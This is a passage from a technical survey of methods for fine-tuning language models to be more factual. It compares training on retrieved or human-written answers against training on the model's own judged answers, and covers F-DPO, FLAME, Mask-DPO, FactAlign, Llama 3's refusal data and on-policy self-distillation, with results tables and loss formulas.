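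Storing more facts at once seems to be harder. On EntityQuestions, which has about 175,000 questions, the 4B model's score rose from 16.4% to 28.2%, half its gain on PopQA, although it also saw each question fewer times. General abilities held up fairly well. The 4B model lost 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.7 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. SFT did much more damage, cutting the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.6 to 0.5.

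In Liu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B gained 22.5 points on PopQA from this kind of training and the base version gained 24.6, so a developer who wants to add facts during fine-tuning would give up little. These results support only a weak version of the paper's argument that the training belongs before instruction tuning because instruction-tuned models are harder to teach new facts.

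### Making preference pairs agree with the facts

Biographies and database questions are narrow tasks. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, worked with general requests and tried to repair a common fault in preference data: judges often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. Where the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. It then trains on this loss:

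$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l) - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)]\big)\Big]$$

After the swap, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 when a true answer is paired with a false one and 0 otherwise. The formula is ordinary DPO when the difference is 0, but when it is 1, the loss becomes small only after the model's margin between the two answers exceeds $\lambda$. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

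With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier table, a pair with a margin of 20 has an ordinary DPO loss of 0.13, and the training push on it has fallen to 12% of its maximum. Under F-DPO, the same pair has a loss of 8.0, and the push is still above 99.9% of its maximum. F-DPO therefore continues to train strongly on factual differences at margins where the push from ordinary DPO is much weaker. But F-DPO, like ordinary DPO, can lower its loss without making the true answer more probable.

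Chaduvula and colleagues took the preferred answers from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, rather than from retrieval or the model in training. They don't say who originally wrote those answers. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, and used the rewritten versions as rejected answers. The final set had 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of which paired a factual answer with a false one. The method is therefore relevant here as an example of outside text serving as a good target when many of the rejected answers are close copies of the preferred ones.

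On held-out prompts from the same data, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3 8B from 0.424 to 0.084, while ordinary DPO cut it to 0.302. The rate fell in six of the seven models and rose in the other, Gemma 2 2B, from 0.098 to 0.116. When Chaduvula and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for one small model, F-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was far larger than the variation between runs.

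However, the measure is much weaker than FActScore. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, without looking up any evidence. It gave each whole answer a mark from 0 to 10, and any mark below 5 counted as a hallucination. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 with human annotators on a sample. But in one of their examples, the judge gave a factuality mark of 1 to an answer that complied with a request for help breaking encryption, and a 9 to an answer that mostly refused. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests rather than better factual accuracy.

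The same judge also rated 49% of the untrained Qwen3 8B's answers on these prompts as inadequate in general helpfulness, and F-DPO reduced that to 12%. The untrained model may have been failing at these prompts for reasons that had little to do with its knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030 after F-DPO.

The paper also contains a result that counts against SFT on outside text. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the untrained Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct option 50.0% of the time. SFT on factually correct answers reduced this to 39.3%, while F-DPO raised it to 58.5%.

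### Models that will still have documents when they answer

The mismatch between the writer of a retrieval-augmented target and the model trained on it disappears if the finished model will also have documents in its prompt. The model then doesn't have to recall a birth year that appears in those documents, and copying it is the right habit to learn.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) groups methods for training retrieval-augmented systems by whether developers train the retriever and the language model independently, in sequence or jointly. RA-DIT, a sequential method, first trains the language model to use retrieved text and then adjusts the retriever to suit the model.

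Finlayson and colleagues reused RA-DIT's training data, which pairs questions and human-written answers with passages from Wikipedia and the web. The people who wrote the answers had not seen the passages, so an answer might not draw on its passages and could even contradict them. Finlayson and colleagues compared these answers with ones the model wrote itself.

They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3 Instruct, some with the passages in the prompt and some without. The same model then compared the candidates with the human answer and picked the most correct one through a knockout tournament. If none was correct, they used a refusal that the model had written. They used the human answer only to choose the training text, which the model wrote itself.

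They tested the trained models on nine question-answering sets and measured precision as the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The final column gives precision with no documents in the prompt. The paper doesn't say which model size that column describes, but its other figures match the 8B model.

| Training | 8B, with documents | 70B, with documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
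| None | 75.9 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| SFT on human answers, no passages in training | 73.4 | 72.9 | 55.1 |
| SFT on human answers, with passages | 79.2 | 75.2 | 44.5 |
| SFT on the model's own selected answers, with passages | 80.6 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| DPO on the model's own selected answers, with passages | 81.1 | 77.1 | 71.1 |

With documents available, training on human answers helped, but training on the model's own answers helped more. The difference was small for the 8B model and about 5 points for the 70B model after SFT. Part of the larger gap arose because the 70B model refused more questions after SFT on its own answers. Its refusal rate was 7 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, and its share of correct answers over all questions was slightly lower (67.9% against 68.2%).

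The last column shows a risk for anyone who wants to use one model both with and without documents. SFT on human answers with passages lowered the model's precision by 25 points when it had no documents. Training on its own answers lowered precision by 4 points with SFT and did not lower it with DPO.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried DPO with the human answer preferred and the model's own answer rejected. They report that in preliminary runs this "catastrophically degrades" accuracy on every question-answering task, but they give no figures. A similar setup failed in the *FLAME* pilot. In Finlayson's runs it failed even though the model had passages in its prompt. Those passages did not always contain the answer, however.

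This experiment suggests that retrieved documents help, but that training a model on other people's wording does not. The best targets were often both retrieval-augmented and self-generated, because the model wrote them with passages in its prompt. Finlayson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that developers should avoid adding new facts after pre-training. Their comparison can't establish that, because the human answers differed in quality as well as in content. Asked when the Orleans hotel in Las Vegas was built, with the date in its prompt, the model trained on human answers replied only that the Orleans was a hotel and casino in Las Vegas. That failure comes from poor training data, not from unknown facts.

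Summarisation provides a cleaner test of outside wording, because the source document always contains the necessary facts. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used reference summaries as preferred answers and inserted errors into copies of them to make the rejected ones. DPO raised the faithfulness score of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters from 0.72 to 0.77, while SFT raised it to 0.73. At 7 billion parameters, the model already scored 0.95 before this training, which left little room for improvement, and both methods raised the score to 0.96.

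How Lakara and colleagues inserted the errors mattered more than how many they inserted. When they replaced names and figures and lightly paraphrased the copy, the small model scored 0.77. When they rewrote at least half of the summary, it scored 0.71, which is below the untrained model. Their explanation is that if the two texts differ too much in style, the model learns the style instead of faithfulness. They also describe RAG-HAT, a 2024 method that applies the idea behind EVER to this setting. It trains a detector to find and describe unsupported statements, then uses the descriptions to correct answers for use in preference pairs.

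### What the extra accuracy costs

Retrieved text can be wrong or irrelevant, and a model that relies on it to write training targets will copy the mistakes into them. When Kang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five documents for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.3%. With their checking procedure, the model declined 5.3% of the questions and got 82.3% of the rest right, so checking the evidence can prevent many of these errors. The procedure also makes mistakes. Kang and colleagues examined 300 items it had marked as lacking evidence and found that the evidence was sufficient for 11% of them. A bad passage does more harm in a training set than at answer time, because it can teach the model a falsehood that affects more than one answer and that no user can trace to a source.

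Facts also go out of date. A system that retrieves documents when it answers can stay current if someone updates them. A model that has memorised a minister's name needs more training when the minister leaves office, and that training may disturb other facts. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this. After continued training alone on the Wikidata questions, Qwen3 4B answered more of them correctly, but the average probability it gave to correct answers fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. They warn that raising the frequency of rare facts risks suppressing other knowledge. Memorisation therefore suits stable facts such as birth years and capital cities better than prices or office-holders.

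The time saved when answering must also be weighed against the trained model's lower accuracy. Correcting 500 training biographies one after another takes about 20 hours at 142 seconds each, the time Kang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is a short time for a service that answers thousands of requests. But the Llama model scored 52.8 after training on corrected drafts, compared with 76.9 when it corrected its drafts with evidence as it answered. Where accuracy matters more than speed, retrieval at answer time is still better.

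The difference in wording may be the easiest drawback to reduce. A developer can let the model write a draft, change only what the evidence contradicts, and use the uncorrected draft as the rejected answer, so that the two texts differ in little besides the facts. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the corrected text, as Liu and colleagues did for short answers, would help keep that text's probability from falling. Kang and colleagues came closest to this design for long answers, but they paired each corrected biography with 20 separately sampled ones rather than with its own draft.

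## The case for training on the model's own answers

After their pilot, Lin and colleagues stopped using retrieved text in training targets and used it only to score answers. The argument for this choice is that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples adds little to what a model learned in pre-training, but can change how often the model gives its better answers. By this argument, a developer should let the model answer from memory, check the answers against documents, and train on the results of the check.

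*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) explains why a pre-trained model might make mistakes about facts it could get right. The cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, so a model that nearly always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but its loss would be high whenever the training text used other words. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, would have a much lower loss. Pre-training can therefore produce a model that favours Paris but sometimes names other cities. Fine-tuning could make it name Paris more consistently without teaching it a new fact.

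### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that most later methods follow. The self-generated DPO condition in the *FLAME* pilot used a version of it.

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Tian and colleagues used ten answers for each biography and six for each medical question.
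2. **Split.** Another model, GPT-3.5, breaks each answer into short claims.
3. **Score.** Each claim gets a score for its likely truth, and the answer gets the average.
4. **Pair.** Every two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Ties drop out.
5. **Train.** The model first goes through SFT on all the sampled answers and then through DPO on the pairs.

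Ten biographies for each of the 296 people in the training set give at most 13,320 pairs. Six questions for each of the 150 medical conditions give at most 13,500.

Tian and colleagues compared two ways to score a claim. In the first, a small model trained for fact-checking checks whether the Wikipedia article on the subject supports the claim. The second uses no documents. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 answers it 20 times. A program then groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 15 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the score is 0.75.

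This confidence score measures how consistently the model answers the question, whether or not the claim agrees with the usual answer. If a biography called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist, that claim would also score 0.75. The method therefore works only if models make most of their false claims on subjects where their answers vary.

The table shows averages per answer for the 59 test people and 50 test conditions.

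| Model | Training | Biographies: precision | Supported / unsupported | Medical: precision | Supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | SFT only | 56.8% | 13.8 / 12.2 | 63.0% | 10.8 / 6.3 |
| Llama 1 7B | DPO, scored by evidence | 81.2% | 14.8 / 3.8 | 70.7% | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | DPO, scored by confidence | 78.3% | 10.6 / 2.9 | 64.2% | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT only | 70.1% | 12.2 / 5.2 | 63.5% | 11.8 / 6.8 |
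| Llama 2 7B | DPO, scored by evidence | 89.5% | 17.1 / 2.0 | 78.3% | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO, scored by confidence | 84.6% | 11.3 / 2.1 | 70.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Scoring by evidence gave higher precision than scoring by confidence in all four comparisons, and it cut unsupported claims without reducing supported ones. Scoring by confidence cut errors in biographies about as much, but it also reduced detail, with the Llama 1 model making 23% fewer supported claims. On medical questions, the same model made slightly more unsupported claims than before.

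The same method scored both the training answers and these results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check a sample of the Llama 1 answers. The human ratings rose from 58% to 85% correct for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, which is good evidence that the gain was real. The training also improved Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Its precision on biographies rose from 74.8% to 83.1% with evidence scoring and to 81.2% with confidence scoring, and it made slightly more supported claims in both cases.

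These gains are much larger than the 3.7-point gain in the *FLAME* pilot, which used the same scoring idea on a model of the same size. The choice of people may explain part of the difference. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people with Wikipedia pages, while the pilot's people ranged from famous to obscure, and a model has more correct answers about famous people for training to bring out.

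These targets also may not all have been strictly self-generated. Tian and colleagues say they sampled the answers in their datasets from Llama 1 7B. If they reused those answers for Llama 2, the better results came from training a newer model on an older model's text.

Evidence scoring needs a suitable document for every prompt, so it works only on subjects that a trusted source covers. Confidence scoring works on any subject but needs far more computation. The 2,960 training biographies contain roughly 77,000 claims, or about 26 each, and answering a question about each claim 20 times takes about 1.5 million short answers. Tian and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by resampling only the names in each answer, but this gave 69% precision on biographies, compared with 84% for whole claims. Both methods are still much cheaper than human checking, which costs about $4 and takes about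 nine minutes per biography.

### How *FLAME* extends the recipe to general requests

An assistant must also write stories and give advice, but Lin and colleagues found that training only for factual accuracy makes a model worse at following instructions. Their full method, which they used on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, applies self-generated targets only to prompts that ask for facts.

They began with 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, each paired with its best human-written answer, and trained a baseline model on these answers with ordinary SFT. They then used this model to classify whether each prompt needed a factual answer. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, unlike "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon."

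The pre-trained model wrote ten answers to each fact-seeking prompt, guided by five examples that a retriever chose from similar requests in the Open Assistant collection. The retriever did not search Wikipedia for facts, so the examples showed the model how people answer such requests without giving it a document about the subject. *FLAME*'s version of SFT trains on these self-generated answers for fact-seeking prompts and on human answers for all others. It does not check the self-generated answers for accuracy at this stage.

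The DPO stage uses another 20,000 prompts. The new SFT model writes four answers to each one, and every answer to a fact-seeking prompt gets two scores. The SFT model itself rates helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a factuality judge uses retrieved evidence to measure the answer's factual precision. Lin and colleagues kept the scores separate because a single quality score tends to favour long, detailed answers and give too little weight to errors.

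Each prompt gives a helpfulness pair, and each fact-seeking prompt can also give a factuality pair, made of the answers with the highest and lowest factual scores. Lin and colleagues discarded the factuality pair if the helpfulness marks of its two answers differed by more than 0.5. Suppose the model writes four histories of coffee, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Supported claims | Factual score | Helpfulness |
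|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| B | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| C | 11 of 22 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| D | 9 of 15 | 0.60 | 3.4 |

In the candidate factuality pair, B is preferred to C. Their helpfulness marks differ by 0.9, so the pair is excluded. If the helpfulness pair also consists of the answers with the highest and lowest marks, C is preferred to B, and this prompt trains the model only towards its least accurate answer.

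If the judge had given C a mark of 3.5, the difference between B and C would be 0.3, and the factuality pair would be kept. B would then be the preferred answer in that pair but the rejected answer in the helpfulness pair, where A is the preferred answer.

The filter keeps factuality pairs from teaching the model to be less helpful. It also makes the two answers in a pair more alike in everything except their accuracy, whereas the pilot's retrieval-augmented pairs differed in both facts and wording. But it discards a lot of data. In the version for which Lin and colleagues report a count, selecting fact-seeking prompts and applying the filter together left 3,315 factuality pairs from the 20,000 prompts.

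### What the 70B models wrote

Lin and colleagues tested the models on the 183 biographies from the pilot and on general fact-seeking prompts, 241 from AlpacaEval ("Alpaca Fact") and 141 from the FAVA collection. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with a baseline's on all of AlpacaEval. A win rate above 50% means that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new model's answers more often. In the first table, which covers SFT, the baseline is the model trained on human answers.

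| SFT targets | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Supported / unsupported | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained, with five example biographies) | – | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – | – |
| Human answers | 50.0% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Self-generated answers for all prompts | 48.1% | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 | 42.0 | 53.3 |
| *FLAME*'s mixture | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |

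The model trained on the mixture scored 4.8 points higher on biographies than the model trained on human answers, and about the same on helpfulness. It made seven fewer unsupported claims per biography and about one fewer supported claim. But on FAVA, the model trained on human answers did just as well, so the benefit of self-generated targets depends on the type of prompt.

The second table adds DPO. Its win rates are relative to the standard procedure, SFT on human answers followed by DPO on helpfulness pairs.

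| SFT targets | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Supported / unsupported | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| *FLAME*'s mixture | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
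| *FLAME*'s mixture | Both (full *FLAME*) | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Full *FLAME* scored 5.6 points above the standard procedure on biographies, with slightly more supported claims and 6.5 fewer unsupported ones. GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so the extra accuracy didn't make the model less helpful. By contrast, DPO on factuality pairs alone cut the win rate to 40.8%.

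Changing the SFT targets produced most of the gain on biographies, adding 4.0 points before the factuality pairs added another 1.6. On Alpaca Fact, the SFT change added 2.3 points and the pairs added 4.8. A developer who wants accuracy on varied questions would therefore lose much of the benefit by adopting only the SFT stage.

Despite these gains, no fine-tuned model matched the pre-trained one on biographies. With five examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 53.1 before any fine-tuning and 47.9 after full *FLAME*. The fine-tuned model made 54 claims per biography, compared with 29 for the pre-trained model, and most of the additional claims were unsupported. *FLAME* therefore reduced the harm that ordinary fine-tuning does to factual accuracy but did not eliminate it. It also made no clear difference on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model only has to recognise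 the true answer.

The 70B comparison is evidence that self-generated targets suit fact-seeking prompts better than volunteers' answers do. Because it had no retrieval-augmented targets, it doesn't show how either would compare with carefully checked answers written from documents.

Lin and colleagues describe sorting prompts as the key to the method. When they removed this step from SFT, so that every prompt had both a human answer and the model's own answers as targets, the win rate fell from 51.2% to 47.6% and the biography score from 49.5 to 48.4.

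Lin and colleagues also removed the sorting of prompts from the DPO stage of a model that had started from human answers, so they made factuality pairs for all prompts. The win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, but the biography score rose by nearly two points. Sorting the prompts therefore mainly protects helpfulness. They also tried sorting the sentences within answers, leaving out those that need no check, such as "Of course", but this lowered the biography score to 42.9. They suspect that the sentence classifier made too many mistakes.

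### Training on sentences instead of whole answers

All of these methods use a single score for each whole answer. If the preferred biography contains nine true sentences and three false ones, DPO can make all twelve more probable. It can also make the true sentences in the rejected biography less probable.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the misleading sentences from the calculation. A judge called ANAH-v2 marks every sentence in each sampled answer as true or false. The answers with the largest and smallest shares of true sentences become the pair, as in *FLAME*. The loss is then

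$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i\in T(y_w)}\Delta_\theta(s_i) \;-\! \sum_{j\in F(y_l)}\Delta_\theta(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

$T(y_w)$ is the set of true sentences in the preferred answer, and $F(y_l)$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one. $\Delta_\theta(s_i)$ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of sentence $s_i$, given the prompt and the sentences before it. The other sentences are not training targets, but they remain in the context for later sentences, so the model can still learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

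Gu and colleagues used a masked form of DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics, then tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 judged true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on the model's own answers raised it to 68.4%, so masking added about 9 points.

However, ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs. Under FActScore, precision on the same test answers rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary DPO. The ranking is the same as under ANAH-v2, but the gain is much smaller. On biographies, which were not in the training set, FActScore rose from 30.3 to 39.4. The model made about half as many unsupported claims (15.2 compared with 31.6), but also 28% fewer supported ones.

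Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, use sentence scores without pairs. Their method extends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each text. Leaving out its weights, the KTO loss for a text $y$ is

$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-\Delta_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

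$z_0$, which is never negative, measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. A good text has a loss below one half only if it has become more probable than at the start. KTO therefore penalises outcome B in the earlier DPO example, where the preferred answer became less probable.

Huang and Chen apply this loss to both whole answers and single sentences, and give the sentence-level loss twice the weight. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. A whole answer counts as good if its $F_1@100$, the combined score of precision and detail with $K = 100$, is above 0.75. They repeat the procedure three times and sample new answers from the latest model each time, which keeps the training text nearly on-policy.

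| Model | Precision | Claims per answer | $F_1@100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B after SFT | 77.4% | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| + FactAlign | 79.6% | 135.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | 71.9% | 121.5 | 80.0 |
| + FactAlign | 78.5% | 132.6 | 87.3 |

The Gemma model's gain came almost entirely from longer answers. They averaged about 108 supported claims, up from 52, but also about 28 unsupported ones, up from 15. The Llama model's answers averaged roughly 17 more supported claims and 6 fewer unsupported ones.

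Both methods train on single sentences, but Mask-DPO made biographies less detailed while FactAlign made answers longer. The scores used to choose the training answers probably explain much of this difference. For Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues ranked answers by the share of true sentences, which a short answer can easily maximise. For FactAlign, Huang and Chen set a threshold that requires at least 60 supported claims. They could also trade precision against detail by changing the mixture of training data.

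Huang and Chen also tested SFT on selected self-generated answers, a comparison the *FLAME* pilot left out. This training raised the Gemma model's precision by only half a point, to 77.9%, and its $F_1@100$ by 6.6 points, to 68.3. One round of FactAlign raised $F_1@100$ to 77.1, and removing its sentence-level loss reduced the score to 73.1. These results suggest that training a model only on its better answers helps less than also training it on what to avoid.

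### Another test of answers written with a document

Gu and colleagues also ran a comparison much like the DPO half of the *FLAME* pilot. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the preferred answers with a reference document for the question in its prompt and the rejected answers without it. In another, InternLM2 7B wrote both. The table shows how Llama did on the 177 test questions after each version of the training.

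| Who wrote the pairs | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | Sentences per answer | FActScore | Supported / unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2% | 5.3 | 19.4 | 6.0 / 21.3 |
| Llama, no document for either answer | 77.5% | 4.0 | 25.6 | 5.9 / 18.6 |
| InternLM, both answers | 59.4% | 4.0 | 21.3 | 5.2 / 16.6 |
| Llama, document for the preferred answer only | 39.4% | 12.6 | 16.2 | 8.0 / 33.1 |

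As in the pilot, training on answers written with a document made the model less accurate than no training at all. The model again wrote much longer answers, and most of the extra claims were unsupported. Unlike the pilot's model, it also made two more supported claims per answer.

This experiment removes one possible explanation for the pilot's result. Many of the pilot's preferred biographies contained false claims, and DPO could have made those claims more probable. If Gu and colleagues still used their mask in this comparison, as their description suggests, the loss rewarded only the sentences in the preferred answers that the judge had marked as true. False statements in the targets would then not explain the damage, except where the judge was wrong.

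Gu and colleagues suggest that the harm came from using different prompts for the two answers in a pair. The InternLM result fits that suggestion, since both answers in each pair of text from another model came from the same source, and that text still helped, though less than the model's own. Gu and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the document also supplied facts that the Llama model may have lacked. But it makes the pilot's DPO result harder to dismiss as one bad training run, because the harm also occurred with a newer model, different questions and a different judge. Of three similar comparisons, only Kang and colleagues' found that retrieval-augmented answers did better than self-generated ones.

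### What Meta did with Llama 3

Meta applied the same view to its widely used Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report, states that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

The procedure starts with Llama 3 reading a passage from its pre-training data and writing a factual question about it. The model then answers the question several times without the passage. Next, Llama 3 acts as a judge, comparing the answers with the passage and rating how informative they are. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, the model writes a refusal, which becomes the training target for that question.

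This procedure trains the model on its own answers and uses the passage only to check whether they are right, not as a source for the target. Because the questions come from the pre-training data, the model has seen each fact, and a wrong answer means that it did not retain the fact or cannot produce it. With questions from elsewhere, the fact might also have been missing from its training. The procedure differs from *FLAME* in its use of refusals, which teach the model to decline a question rather than choose a better answer.

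### Facts that the model never samples

The main argument for retrieval-augmented targets was that selecting among a model's samples cannot supply a fact that none of them contains. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often all the samples miss the right answer, and tested whether the missing facts are absent from the model or only hard to elicit.

Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, 1,000 times per question. For 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong, so even a perfect judge choosing among the samples would have found a correct answer to only 44%. The models' ordinary single answers were correct 21% of the time, so selecting among samples could still have raised accuracy considerably.

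Gekhman and colleagues then tested what the models had stored. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

They calculated $K$ with scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer. They also calculated it with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not memorise the test answers. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every output score does. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

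For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong answer.

For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. These make up about one in six of the questions that the models never answered correctly. For the rest, the probe found no such knowledge, and a developer would probably have to teach the model the fact from an outside source. A better probe might find more, and results may differ for larger models.

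Hidden knowledge complicates the case for self-generated targets. The model represents some facts that are counted as unknown because they never appear in repeated sampling. For example, a retrieval-augmented target containing "Volvo Buses" might help the model express something it already represents. Training only on the model's own samples would exclude that answer, though it might still raise the probability of the shorter answer "Volvo", which the model sometimes gave.

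Self-generated targets reduce the risk of training a model to state things it doesn't know, but they don't remove it. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a correct answer that turns up a few times in 1,000 samples may be a lucky guess. If a factuality judge picks the one biography in ten that happened to give the right year, DPO rewards the model for a guess.

Gu and colleagues argue that training on self-generated answers does more than redistribute probability among answers the model already gives. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the model before and after Mask-DPO and kept the best. If training had only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should have caught up as the number of samples grew. With one sample, the untrained model scored 47.8% and the trained one 70.7%. With the best of 256, the untrained model still trailed, at 81.0% to 94.1%.

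Gu and colleagues conclude that the difference did not close and that training had changed the model's internal knowledge. But the difference shrank from 23 points to 13, and the trained model was by then close to the maximum score. The score is also the share of sentences that are true, so a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained model could state any fact the untrained model would never have sampled.

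## The case for letting a teacher with retrieval grade the model's own answers

Self-generated targets leave out facts that the model never samples, while retrieval-augmented targets supply them in wording that isn't the model's own. A hybrid method tries to avoid both problems. The model first answers without documents. A copy of the model, with the relevant document in its prompt, then assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards the copy's.

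Researchers call the copy the teacher, the model in training the student, and the method on-policy self-distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the name "on-policy context distillation" for much the same procedure. The factuality judge in *FLAME* also uses documents only to assess the model's own answers, but it gives each answer one score, whereas this teacher gives a correction at every token.

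### How the teacher corrects a sentence

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the document, and $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens that the student $\pi_\theta$ samples from the question alone. At position $t$, both models read the words the student has written so far, $y_{<t}$, but only the teacher $\pi_T$ reads the document. $D$ measures how far apart their predictions for the next token are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $v$ for each token in the vocabulary, it has two versions:

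$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the student writes "She was born in Vienna" about the invented botanist, whose Wikipedia article gives Trieste as her birthplace. The table treats each city as one token and all remaining words as another. The last two columns show how strongly a training step pushes each token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) up or down. Under forward KL, this push is $q - p$.

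| Next word after "She was born in" | Student | Teacher with the article | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
| Rome | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Trieste | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.88 | +0.12 |
| All other words | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.22 | +0.23 |

Both versions lower "Vienna" and raise "Trieste", even though the student never wrote "Trieste".

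The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most for unfamiliar facts. Reverse KL weights each correction by the student's own probability, so the correction to "Trieste", which the student gives a probability of 0.02, is smaller than the corrections to all the other words combined. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) derived their method with reverse KL in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* but found that forward KL worked best in practice.

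Shenfeld and colleagues also show why it makes sense to call this grading. If the teacher's behaviour is close to the best the student could reach in one update, training with reverse KL is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x,z) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The reward for a piece of text is positive if the document makes that text more probable. In the example, the reward for "Vienna" is log(0.03/0.50), or −2.8, and the reward for "Trieste" would be +3.8.

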